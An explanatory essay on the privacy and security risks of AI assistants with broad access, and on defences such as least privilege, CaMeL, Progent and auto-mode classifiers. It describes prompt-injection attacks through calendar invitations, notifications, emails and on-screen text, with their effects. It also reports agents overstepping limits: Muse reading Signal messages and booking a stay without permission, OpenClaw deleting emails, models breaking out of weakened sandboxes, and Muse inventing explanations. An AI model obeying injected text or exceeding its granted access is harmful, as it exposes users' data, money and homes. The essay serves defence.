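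The owner's approval is a poor substitute for Lisa's. In Yan's simulation, many people let the assistant read private messages that their task didn't require, and the people who had written those messages had no part in the decision. Asking everyone for permission would not work well either. In a group chat of 30 people, each member could receive requests from the other 29 members' assistants, and would probably soon approve them as automatically as developers approve requests from Claude Code. Lisa could refuse to write to anyone who uses an assistant, but she would first have to find out who does.

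## What has gone wrong when assistants had broad access?

Researchers have taken control of assistants by sending the user an invitation, an email or a text message. In the best-documented cases, these attacks took place only in the laboratory, and the users who reported losing money or emails had assistants that no one had attacked.

### Gemini and the calendar invitation

In early 2025 Gemini could read a user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive, control smart-home devices and open other apps on an Android phone, all in one conversation. Anyone who knew the user's email address could send them a calendar invitation, and Gemini would read it when the user asked about the week's meetings.

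*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attacks that used instructions for Gemini placed in invitations, emails and shared documents. Gemini deleted calendar events, leaked emails, gave away the user's location and started a Zoom video stream. It also opened the windows and turned on the boiler in an apartment. Gemini needs to read the calendar to tell a user when dinner is on Thursday, but it also had control of the apartment's windows while it answered.

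The researchers rated the danger of each attack with a method adapted from a security standard for cars. They based impact on the worst of the attack's financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Opening a window counts as severe because a burglar could climb in, while deleting a meeting counts as minor. They calculated likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3 for factors such as the equipment an attacker needs and what the victim has to do.

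For example, an attack might need a laptop (3), a competent hacker (2), no special timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and one ordinary question from the victim (2). These scores average 2.5, which counts as "very likely" under the method. With a severe impact, the risk is "very high".

By this method, 73% of the threats rated high to critical. "Likelihood" measures how easy an attack would be, so the 73% is not a user's chance of being attacked or the share of attempted attacks that succeed.

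The researchers attacked only their own accounts, so nobody else was harmed. They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers, programs that look for injected instructions. The researchers rated the risk that remains with such defences as very low to medium.

### Gemini and the text message

That estimate soon looked optimistic, because on 17 August 2025 SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, told Google that it could bring back almost all of the same effects through notifications. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes the research.

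Gemini's voice assistant could read out notifications from messaging apps, and it was still connected to the smart home and other apps. It read the notifications through Utilities, one of the connections that Google had opened in July to people who had turned off Gemini Apps Activity. An attacker no longer had to get anything into the victim's calendar and could instead use any app that could make a message appear on the phone, including WhatsApp, Signal and ordinary text messaging.

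In SafeBreach's demonstrations, Gemini again opened windows and started a Zoom stream. It also read out an invented message as if from one of the victim's real contacts, which could convince a driver who can't look at the screen. The researchers got Gemini to store a false fact in its long-term memory and to schedule a daily reading of the victim's recent messages. Because that memory is tied to the user's Google account, the effects could spread from the phone to a tablet or a smart speaker.

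Google's new confirmations did not stop this, because SafeBreach found a way to make the user's "yes" to a harmless question count as permission for something else. The experiments with approval prompts showed that people often approve requests they should refuse, but here even a careful user would have seen only the harmless question.

SafeBreach reports no victims. On 14 November 2025, almost three months after SafeBreach's report, Google confirmed that an improved classifier stopped the attacks. SafeBreach published its account in June 2026. Gemini is now better at recognising hostile text, but it can still read notifications from every app.

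### Assistants with a full inbox

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, can search an organisation's emails and documents. The employer normally sets up this access, so an employee may never have chosen it.

In 2025 Aim Security found that an email from an outsider could make Copilot retrieve internal information and send it out in a form the attacker could read. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity of the attack, which became known as EchoLeak, at 9.3 out of 10, while the American government's vulnerability database listed it at 7.5. Both listed the attack as requiring no account for the attacker and no click from the victim.

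*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, calls this the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it affected a product many companies were using. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers.

A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail and it could browse the web. Instructions hidden in an email made the assistant search the inbox for sensitive material and send it to the attacker's website. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

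ShadowLeak would have been hard for a victim to notice. The request to the attacker's site came from OpenAI's servers, so it might leave no trace in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring software.

### Agents that operate a phone from a computer

Attackers can also plant instructions on the screen. In July 2026, *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues) tested five open-source agents that operate an Android phone from a connected computer. The agents could see the whole screen, tap and type because the user had turned on USB debugging, a feature meant for app developers.

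The researchers tried seven attacks, each relying on a malicious app already installed on the phone. Every agent was vulnerable to at least six. When the app displayed a fake login page, the agents tried to enter the user's credentials in all 20 trials. AI models could also read text on the screen that was too faint for a person to see. In the most serious demonstration, the researchers combined several attacks, and the app on the phone ran commands on the computer.

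Requiring an agent to ask the user before sensitive actions may not help against such an attack, because the agent often judges from the screen which actions are sensitive, and the attacker has altered what the screen shows.

The study involved no real victims, and the researchers notified the agents' developers. It provides little evidence about Gemini's virtual window or Siri, because the researchers didn't test built-in assistants or iPhones. An owner who installs apps only from a well-policed store is also less likely to have the malicious app. Still, the results are a warning about agents that use debugging or accessibility features because the operating system offers nothing more suitable.

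### Have criminals used prompt injection?

In April 2026 Google and the security company Forcepoint each reported on prompt injections found outside research. A planted instruction is evidence only of an attempted attack. To establish that the attack worked, an investigator would also need evidence that an assistant read the instruction, obeyed it and had enough access to do harm.

The lack of known victims in the cases above is encouraging but weak evidence that none exist. Someone who comes home to an open window is unlikely to suspect that a calendar invitation caused it, and an attack like ShadowLeak may leave no trace on the victim's device. Criminals may also have less need for prompt injection while simpler methods work, such as malicious apps that read login codes from notifications.

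### Did Muse read messages without permission?

The complaints about Muse, the Meta assistant that Amazon blocks, did not involve an attacker. Meta released it in September 2026, and people have since downloaded it more than 10 million times. On a Mac, it can work with files, messages, calendars, notes and mail.

Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, said that Muse had asked him about a conversation in his Mac's Messages app, although he hadn't given it access to his messages. According to an account quoted in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026), Muse told Aten that it had seen only notification previews, but it had no good answer when he asked how it received them. On 28 September, AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) accused Muse of taking old and new messages and uploading them to Meta's cloud, even when users had told it not to.

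Meta denied this. Its communications chief, Andy Stone, said that Muse could read messages only if the user turned on both Full Disk Access and Muse's own connector for Messages, according to IT之家's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026). Another executive, David Singleton, said that even a bug in Muse could not bypass these protections. Aten maintains that Full Disk Access was off.

The Mac developer Manton Reece tested part of Meta's claim on his own computer. His app, like Muse, runs outside the sandbox, but macOS still refused to let it open the Messages database without Full Disk Access (Reece, 2026, *Muse privacy and trust*). When he tried an indirect route, macOS showed an approval prompt, which Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse had probably not read the database without permission, and that it had made up its story about the notifications.

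However, Muse has other ways to read a message. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes work Reuters did with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group. On a Mac, Muse read Signal messages through the accessibility and screenshot permissions it had received during set-up, without using a connector. Something similar might have happened to Aten, though nobody has established that. Stone and Singleton were describing the protection around one database, which no longer covers a message once it is on the screen.

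The dispute also shows why users need a reliable record of what an assistant has read. Aten could only ask Muse, and assistants can make up explanations.

### Muse, Signal and a bank balance

The evidence is stronger for Android. Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's Signal message. "I definitely did not grant it access to other apps", she wrote in an internal post. A colleague replied that Muse had permission to read notifications by default. The Reuters testers reproduced this on an Android phone, but the same requests failed on an iPhone (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*).

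In *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026), a Meta spokesperson said that Android users have to opt in to notification access, and that employees test different versions of Muse from the public one. Both accounts may be accurate, since a user can approve notification access while setting up a new app without realising how much it covers. The employee's sister, like Lisa, had no say in it.

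Other complaints may have had nothing to do with access. During a chat about fishing weather, Muse told an employee the balances of two bank accounts, although he had never discussed banking with it. He feared the accounts belonged to somebody else. A member of Meta's AI team said that built-in prompts push Muse to start conversations between sessions, and that it seemed to be making things up in response. Ma writes that these messages were confirmed to be made up, but Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real.

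One employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Meta described the cases Reuters raised as "isolated incidents" and said it had already dealt with many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts. Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what Muse does.

Muse's access also makes ordinary software bugs more dangerous. According to a report that Tsai quotes, the security researcher Patrick Wardle found a flaw that could let another program on the same Mac capture a user's spoken requests and take over their Muse account. This is more serious than a similar flaw in a dictation app because a Muse account may also give access to the user's files and email.

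### Apple narrows its permissions

Apple responded by changing the Mac's permissions. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test version of macOS 27.3 from November in which users can limit a broad permission to particular apps or folders, or make an app ask each time. A reminder appears in the menu bar when one app uses the more powerful of the new permissions to control another, and some testers have complained that they can't dismiss it.

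Apple had already warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways users didn't fully understand, and that more autonomous agents would increase the risk. Paul links the November change to Aten's accusation.

The new limits apply only to new requests, so anyone who gave Muse broad access in September will keep that permission after the update unless they change it. Developers of backup and assistive software can ask Apple for an exemption, so Apple will decide which programs may still request access in the old way.

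### Emails sent and deleted

ChatGPT sent emails after a researcher told it to "continue", according to the researcher's account in *Nature* (2026). The researcher could not take the emails back. Someone who types "continue" may mean only the next step, but an assistant with permission to send email can treat it as approval for all the remaining steps.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta. In a post in February 2026, Yue wrote that she had told it to confirm with her before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She thought the size of the inbox had caused OpenClaw to condense its record of the session and lose her instruction.

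Yue had set a sensible limit, but it existed only as an instruction to the model, and OpenClaw still had permission to delete email. If the mail service had given it read-only access, OpenClaw could not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

### Tests of Claude

Developers also test how often their models overstep when given the opportunity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from November. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

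That is a large improvement between the two models, but it does not mean a phone assistant will overstep in 3% of its tasks. Anthropic had weakened the barrier to see what the model would do, whereas a phone's operating system would block many of the same attempts. Test scenarios also give the model an opportunity to overstep that most everyday tasks don't. Siri and Gemini run on other models, which could do better or worse.

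The result could also understate the problem. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Even a much lower rate would matter for an assistant that handles millions of requests a day.

### Would narrower defaults have helped?

In most of these cases, the assistant misused access that someone had granted it for another purpose, so the operating system had no basis for blocking the misuse.

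| Case | A narrower default | What it would have prevented | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and invitations | No control of the home or other apps during a question about the calendar | The open windows and the Zoom stream | False answers about the calendar |
| Gemini and notifications | Notification reading off | The attack, for people who don't use the feature | The risk to people who have their messages read aloud |
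| EchoLeak | No internal documents while Copilot handles an outsider's email | The leak of those documents | Misleading summaries of the email |
| ShadowLeak | No web browsing while the inbox is open to the assistant | The leak | The risk in tasks that need both |
| Agents run from a computer | No use of debugging features | The commands on the computer | Deceptive text on the screen |
| Muse and Signal on Android | Notifications only from apps the user picks | The unexpected reading of Signal | Reading in the apps the user picked |
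| Muse and the bank balances | None, if Muse invented them | Nothing | Invented messages |
| Muse and the Airbnb booking | Approval of every payment | A booking the user never saw | Payments approved out of habit |
| ChatGPT's emails | Approval of every message | Sending on the word "continue" | Messages approved out of habit |
| OpenClaw | Read-only access to email | The deletions | Bad suggestions about what to delete |

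The case for a narrower default is clearest with Muse and Signal, because the same assistant, given the same requests on an iPhone, could not read the messages. Aten's case isn't in the table because nobody knows which permission Muse used, if any.

Narrower access would also have helped in the ChatGPT and OpenClaw cases, because each assistant had a power that its user didn't want it to use yet.

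EchoLeak and ShadowLeak are harder to prevent with a restrictive default. People connect an assistant to their inbox so that it will read their email, much of which comes from strangers. Blocking inbox access by default would protect people who never wanted the feature, but those who turned it on would still face the same attack unless something also limited what the assistant could do after reading a stranger's message.

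## Can least privilege work when the next task is unknown?

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out least privilege in 1975 as one of eight principles for protecting information in computers. Another, fail-safe defaults, is that a program should have no access unless someone has decided to grant it. Somebody soon complains if a designer wrongly refuses access, but access allowed by mistake may go unnoticed.

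Both principles are easiest to apply when somebody knows the job in advance. A payroll program does the same work every month, so an administrator can list the files it needs. A phone's owner can't write such a list for an assistant, which may need the calendar on Monday and the bank account on Tuesday. Vendors have mostly responded by asking for broad access during set-up, before there is any task. Researchers have built several systems that instead grant rights when the task arrives, but these suit a specific request like moving the dinner much better than an open-ended one like "sort out my week".

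### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse a permission it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to files there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

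The compiler had authority to write to the billing file, but the user did not. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources and had no way to specify which one it was using. His solution was a capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and gives the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler would use its own ticket only for the statistics. A user with no ticket for the billing file could not have made the compiler overwrite it.

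An assistant that reads the restaurant's email is in a similar position to the compiler. It holds the user's authority over messages and money, while the restaurant has none. But the compiler received file names separately from its instructions, whereas a language model gets the user's request and the email in one stream of text.

Checking the assistant's identity doesn't help, because it really is the user's assistant. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised.

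### Why a good filter is not enough

One defence is a filter that looks for hostile text before the assistant acts on it. Suppose one hostile message in 1,000 gets past the filter and takes control of the assistant. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If only one message in 10,000 succeeded, the chance would still be almost 10%.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. They would not be independent if the attacker sent the same email 1,000 times, because a filter that blocks one copy will probably block the rest. An attacker who changes the wording after each failure could do better than 63%. An attacker could also send one such message to each of 100 million users and expect about 100,000 successes, whether or not the attempts were independent.

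Filters can also block legitimate work. *CT0* (2026) tested guards based on AI models against two fixed attacks. One guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the agent then completed only 13 of 32 ordinary tasks, down from 23. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. So a filter can stop most attacks while blocking little legitimate work, at least when the attacks stay the same.

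Attackers can adapt to the filter. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks developed against the filter succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had with no filter. A filter is a useful extra layer, but the assistant's permissions determine what an attacker can do when it fails.

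### When the user's choice grants the right

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed that a user's ordinary action should also grant permission. An app that needs a photo includes a camera button supplied by the operating system. When the user presses it, the app receives one photo. The user doesn't need a separate approval prompt, because pressing the button already shows what they want.

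The operating system has to make sure the press is genuine. In the prototype, an app could not draw over the button or trigger a press itself. The button worked only after it had been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app could not slip it under a finger that was about to tap something else.

Access could last for one use, for a session such as a video recording, for scheduled occasions, or permanently. A study of 100 popular Android apps found that 91 needed only access tied to something the user did. At the time, Android gave all of them permanent access to whatever they had listed at installation.

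Users can give an assistant this kind of access by attaching a file to a request, but only if they know which file it needs. The prototype's design allowed a spoken command for a single action, such as "Take a picture", to grant a right. A request such as "Move Thursday's dinner" doesn't specify which email, booking or conversation the assistant should open. Something has to translate the request into rights, and if the assistant's own model does this unchecked, the assistant chooses its own permissions.

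The user's choice also doesn't make the material safe. Roesner and colleagues treated malicious content as a separate problem. A user who chooses the restaurant's email has authorised the assistant to read all of it, including any hidden instructions.

Limiting each right to one task and a short time still helps. If the right to read Lisa's conversation ends once she has her message, an attacker who sends a hostile email next month cannot use it. However, prompt injection usually starts while the assistant is working, because that is when it reads the hostile text. The task's rights are active at that point, so they need to be narrow as well as brief.

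### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler test. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy input.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes something or communicates with the outside world.

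A session here means work that shares the same context, which is the text the model can draw on. A task that requires all three properties needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

Meta's rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta" but covers more than data leaks. An assistant that reads a stranger's invitation and then opens the apartment windows has all three properties listed in the rule, even if no private information leaves the home.

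Moving the dinner also involves all three, so the developer has to restrict one. The travel assistant in Meta's example keeps [A] and [B] and restricts [C]. It asks the user to confirm any action, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit, and it opens only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it constructed itself. An agent could otherwise leak data by putting it in an address and opening the page.

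In the dinner example, the rule again results in approval prompts, which people often approve out of habit. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without thinking, and that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes. The rule is also only advice, and Meta's own assistant, Muse, has all three properties. According to one employee, Muse made a booking without permission.

The rule is most useful when a developer can split a task. One session could read restaurant reviews on the web without access to private data, and another could move the booking without access to the web. This works only if the first session passes on something simple, such as the name of a restaurant, because a page of text may carry hostile instructions into the second session.

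### Rules for each task

Progent, a system from the University of California, Berkeley and the University of California, Santa Barbara, checks each of an agent's actions against a list of rules (Shi, He and colleagues, *Progent*, 2025). The rules specify which function the agent may call and which values it may supply. For the dinner, one rule could allow a payment only if the amount is $40 and the recipient is the restaurant. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, which is a fail-safe default.

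Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's words. It may propose changes as the agent learns more. For instance, after the agent finds the booking reference, the model can narrow "change a booking" to "change this booking".

A hostile email can influence these proposals, so Progent compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. Progent applies the new rules automatically if they allow nothing that the old ones blocked, and otherwise requires approval. A line in the restaurant's email might lead the model to propose a rule for forwarding the user's messages, but the solver would detect that the new rule allows more than the old ones did.

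In the researchers' tests, only 6% of updates needed approval, few enough for a user to take each one seriously. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text could make Progent's updates loosen its limits. The approval step protects against this only if the approver is prepared to refuse.

### Planning without reading the email

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a planning model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A separate, quarantined model reads emails and other untrusted material. It can return a value, such as a date, but it has no tools and cannot change the plan. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.

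For the dinner, the planning model might write something like this:

```
dinner = calendar.find(day="Thursday", guest="Lisa")
email  = mail.find(sender=dinner.restaurant)
ref    = extract(email, "booking reference")
table  = booking.check(ref, day="Friday")
if not table.free: stop_and_ask_user()
booking.move(ref, day="Friday")
calendar.move(dinner, day="Friday")
messages.send(to="Lisa", text="Dinner has moved to Friday")
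booking.pay(ref, amount=40)
```

The quarantined model runs in the third line. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's recent messages to a stranger, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can only return a wrong booking reference. The plan has no step that forwards messages, and the planning model never sees the email.

Even when the steps are fixed, an attacker could change a value they use, such as a payee's account number taken from the email. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these records before every call. A rule might say that the amount of a payment has to come from the user's request. The $40 deposit would pass because the user named that amount, but if the email raised it to $400, the new amount would fail.

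The comparison below assumes that a broad assistant already has standing access to everything it needs, and that in the CaMeL-style design each right applies only while the relevant line of the plan runs.

| Step | Rights under broad standing access | Rights under the CaMeL-style design | What a hostile email could still change under the CaMeL-style design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the dinner | Read all calendars, email and messages; send, book and pay | Read Thursday's calendar entries | Nothing, because the assistant has not opened it |
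| Read the email | All of the same rights | Read email from this restaurant | The booking reference |
| Check Friday | All of the same rights | Look up one booking | Which booking the assistant looks up |
| Move the dinner | All of the same rights | Change one booking and one calendar entry | Which of the user's bookings moves |
| Tell Lisa | All of the same rights | Send Lisa one fixed sentence | Whether the sentence is true |
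| Pay | All of the same rights | Pay $40 towards one booking | Which booking receives the $40 |
| Afterwards | All of the same rights | None | Nothing |

The email could make an assistant with broad access search for private messages, send them to a stranger or attempt a larger payment. Under the CaMeL-style design, it could mainly do harm by supplying the wrong reference. If the user also has a table booked elsewhere next week, the assistant might move that booking instead and pay the deposit there. Checking that the reference belongs to Thursday's dinner would prevent this, but only if someone anticipates the need for that check.

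A small change to the plan could reopen a route for the attacker. A helpful planner might add "a note from the restaurant" to Lisa's message, and the note could contain a link to a fake payment page. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also points out that plans written in a form of Python are hard to analyse before they run, which makes it harder to guarantee that information will not leak.

An operating system could enforce the table's limits itself only if it offered narrow permissions. If an assistant's maker ran CaMeL on top of today's broad permissions, the user would have to trust the maker's software to use only part of them.

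### What the tests show

AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark that tests agents on simulated banking, travel, email and workplace chat. It has 97 ordinary tasks, and *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 combinations of a task and an attack. Researchers measure how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's. An agent can do both in the same run, for example by paying the user's bill and then forwarding their inbox to the attacker.

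Shi and colleagues reported that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little loss of completed tasks. To imitate a careless user, they had set it to accept every proposed expansion. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, the rate fell to zero. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks.

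These success rates are less informative about current agents. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, found that AgentDojo's standard attack no longer worked on their agent even without a defence, so a defence could show a zero success rate against it while contributing nothing. They instead tested each defence on actions that the task didn't need, whether or not the agent would ever attempt them.

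The researchers weighted these actions by the harm each could do. Unnecessarily reading the user's own data counted as 1, while an irreversible action involving money or another person counted as 27. The larger the weighted share a defence allows, the further it falls short of least privilege. They also counted the benchmark attacks for which a defence would permit every necessary action.

Besides Progent and CaMeL, the tests covered Permission Assistant, a model that predicts whether the user would allow an action; AC4A, which writes a set of access rules once for each task; and Claude Code's auto mode. In all the results below, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules or judged the actions.

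| Defence | Unneeded rights left open, weighted by harm | Benchmark attacks it would permit | Ordinary tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |

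The top four systems are too close to rank by the rights they leave open, but they differ greatly in usefulness. Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount open, yet the agent completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. Vendors therefore can't assume that a defence is safer because it blocks more of the user's work. Still, an ideal set of rules, written with the answers known in advance, left only 0.2% open, so even the better systems granted far more than the tasks required.

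CaMeL reduced task completion by more than the earlier description suggests. Sharma and colleagues measured a loss of 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at writing plans. That is plausible, but these results don't support it, although they are a single comparison and the smaller model completed fewer tasks to begin with.

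One banking task closely resembles the dinner deposit. A landlord's notice raises the rent, so the agent has to change a standing payment from 1,100 to 1,200. Progent allowed the correct change, but it also allowed the agent to set the payment to 0 or 12,000. CaMeL blocked every change, including the correct one, presumably because the new amount came from a notice that an attacker could have altered. Permission Assistant allowed only the correct amount.

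The dinner request is easier for CaMeL because the user stated the $40 deposit. If the user had said "pay whatever deposit they want", a strict system would have to stop and ask, while a loose one would let the restaurant choose the amount.

### When a model approves the actions

With automated approval, a model judges each action as it comes up. This requires no advance plan, so it can handle requests that CaMeL can't. Anthropic uses a classifier for this in Claude Code's auto mode, partly because some of its own agents had overreached. According to Anthropic, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code project, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

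The classifier interrupted people less often only by letting more overreaching actions through, according to results from Anthropic's own tests reported by the blog gu-log (2026). A quick first check wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching actions. Adding a further check reduced the wrongful stops to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

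The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real examples, of which about nine were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Even 30% looks low compared with the miss rate of Anthropic's human testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, although the two tests used different material.

Later tests were more encouraging about deliberate attacks. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 prompt-injection attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against auto mode. A similar feature in OpenAI's Codex let through 5.8% of them. But even if the attempts were independent, auto mode's true failure rate could still be about 0.4%, and at that rate 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success.

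Auto mode did worse when Sharma and colleagues measured how much it would permit, leaving open about three times as many unneeded rights, weighted by harm, as the other defences. This is partly because it looks for dangerous actions and does not try to block every unnecessary one. It also relies on the user's instructions. When the researchers put a proposed action in the user's message, auto mode allowed it every time. That is reasonable if the user wrote the message, but it offers no protection when someone tricks them into pasting a harmful request.

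Ambiguous cases may be much harder. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, in a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were file changes that bypassed the classifier. The scenarios don't represent everyday use, so the figure is a poor guide to how often auto mode fails in practice, but it suggests that the classifier is weakest when the user's wishes are unclear.

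An agent's own judgement about when to ask for permission has the same weakness. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models from five families responded correctly about 90% of the time when they had permission. When they lacked it and had to ask, they were right 65% to 80% of the time, depending on how strictly the researchers scored the answers.

### Open-ended requests

A user who says "Do whatever the restaurant's email asks" lets the restaurant make part of the decision. CaMeL's planning model cannot write the steps in advance, because they are in a message it is not allowed to read. Progent can let the agent read the email and then propose new rules, but the approver has to tell a legitimate request from an attack, and both arrive in the same email.

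Attackers benefit from this freedom. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests, an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out 66.7% of the attacks when the user had left the choice of action open, compared with 13.9% when the user had fully specified the task.

A system could first ask the user to narrow the request, for example by confirming the date, the restaurant and the most they will pay. This makes an open-ended request specific enough for rules to cover. It also takes time, and someone who wants an assistant to deal with forty emails may not want to answer a question about each.

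### Screen automation

Rules are easiest to write for declared app functions, because a call to "send message" names the action and the recipient. With screen automation, the agent may specify only a position to click. The same click could confirm a booking or delete it, depending on what the app shows there. Progent's rules did not cover agents that work through a graphical interface.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to such agents. The planning model never sees the screen. It writes a plan with many branches, such as one for handling a cookie notice, and a quarantined model checks the screen to determine which branch applies. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo.

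The design preserved up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counted as successful if any of five attempts worked. With one attempt, the figure was 28%. Repeated attempts would be a problem for a task like moving a dinner reservation, particularly if each could charge the user's card.

A hostile page could still steer the agent into the wrong branch of its plan. The researchers placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a routine step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped only some versions of the attack. On a booking site, an advertisement could imitate the button for Friday's table.

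*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) instead describes masking parts of the screen that may contain hostile text and showing the planner a placeholder. This could work well for an advertisement beside the booking form. Masking is harder to use when the agent needs the untrusted text, such as the restaurant's new terms.

### Wrong rules and permitted harm

Someone also has to label what each function does correctly. In tests by Yan, a language model labelled the consequences of software tools from their names and descriptions. It identified the main consequence 90% of the time but the full set only 72.5% of the time. A function called "change booking" might also charge a cancellation fee, and if the label omits the fee, a rule against spending won't block the charge.

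A correct rule can still allow harm. The user has to let the assistant move the booking, so it could do so because the restaurant falsely claims to have a table on Friday. The assistant can also misread the calendar with no attacker involved. Even if it is allowed to send only one message, to the right person and in the approved words, that message can send Lisa to dinner on the wrong day.

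## Who may spend the user's money?

An assistant can text Lisa without anyone else's agreement, but it can't pay the restaurant's $40 deposit alone. The restaurant sends a payment request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card, and the bank can refuse it. The bank can check the amount, the recipient and often whether the cardholder approved, though it knows nothing about the dinner.

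A user can cap a payment at, say, $40, but has no comparable way to cap how much of someone's private life an assistant may reveal. Some payments can be reversed through a refund from the seller or a dispute with the card issuer. If the parties can't agree, payment law has rules about who takes the loss.

### Basket, card and charge

A user who says "book it" may be granting any of three rights:

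- **Filling a basket.** The assistant picks Friday's table, enters the user's name and stops at the payment page.
- **Using stored payment details.** The assistant selects the user's saved card, or enters its number.
- **Authorising the charge.** The assistant agrees, on the user's behalf, that the restaurant may take $40.

Many apps combine selecting a card and agreeing to a charge. If the booking app has a saved card, one tap on "Confirm" does both. A user who approves "Friday at seven" may not have noticed that the booking requires a deposit.

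OpenAI advises developers who build shopping plugins for ChatGPT to show the goods in the plugin and then send the buyer to the shop's own checkout. That way, ChatGPT needs permission to fill a basket but not to pay.

### Does anything enforce the confirmation?

By default, Gemini prepares a purchase and leaves the user to confirm the payment. *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* (Brooks, 2026) gives the example of Gemini finding a class syllabus in Gmail and putting the books in a shopping basket, with only "the final confirmation" left to the user. But Google doesn't identify any part of Android that would block a purchase if Gemini failed to ask for confirmation. In a booking app, paying may take the same kind of tap as choosing a table. Unless the app or the bank requires a fingerprint or a code, the user is relying on Gemini to ask before it pays.

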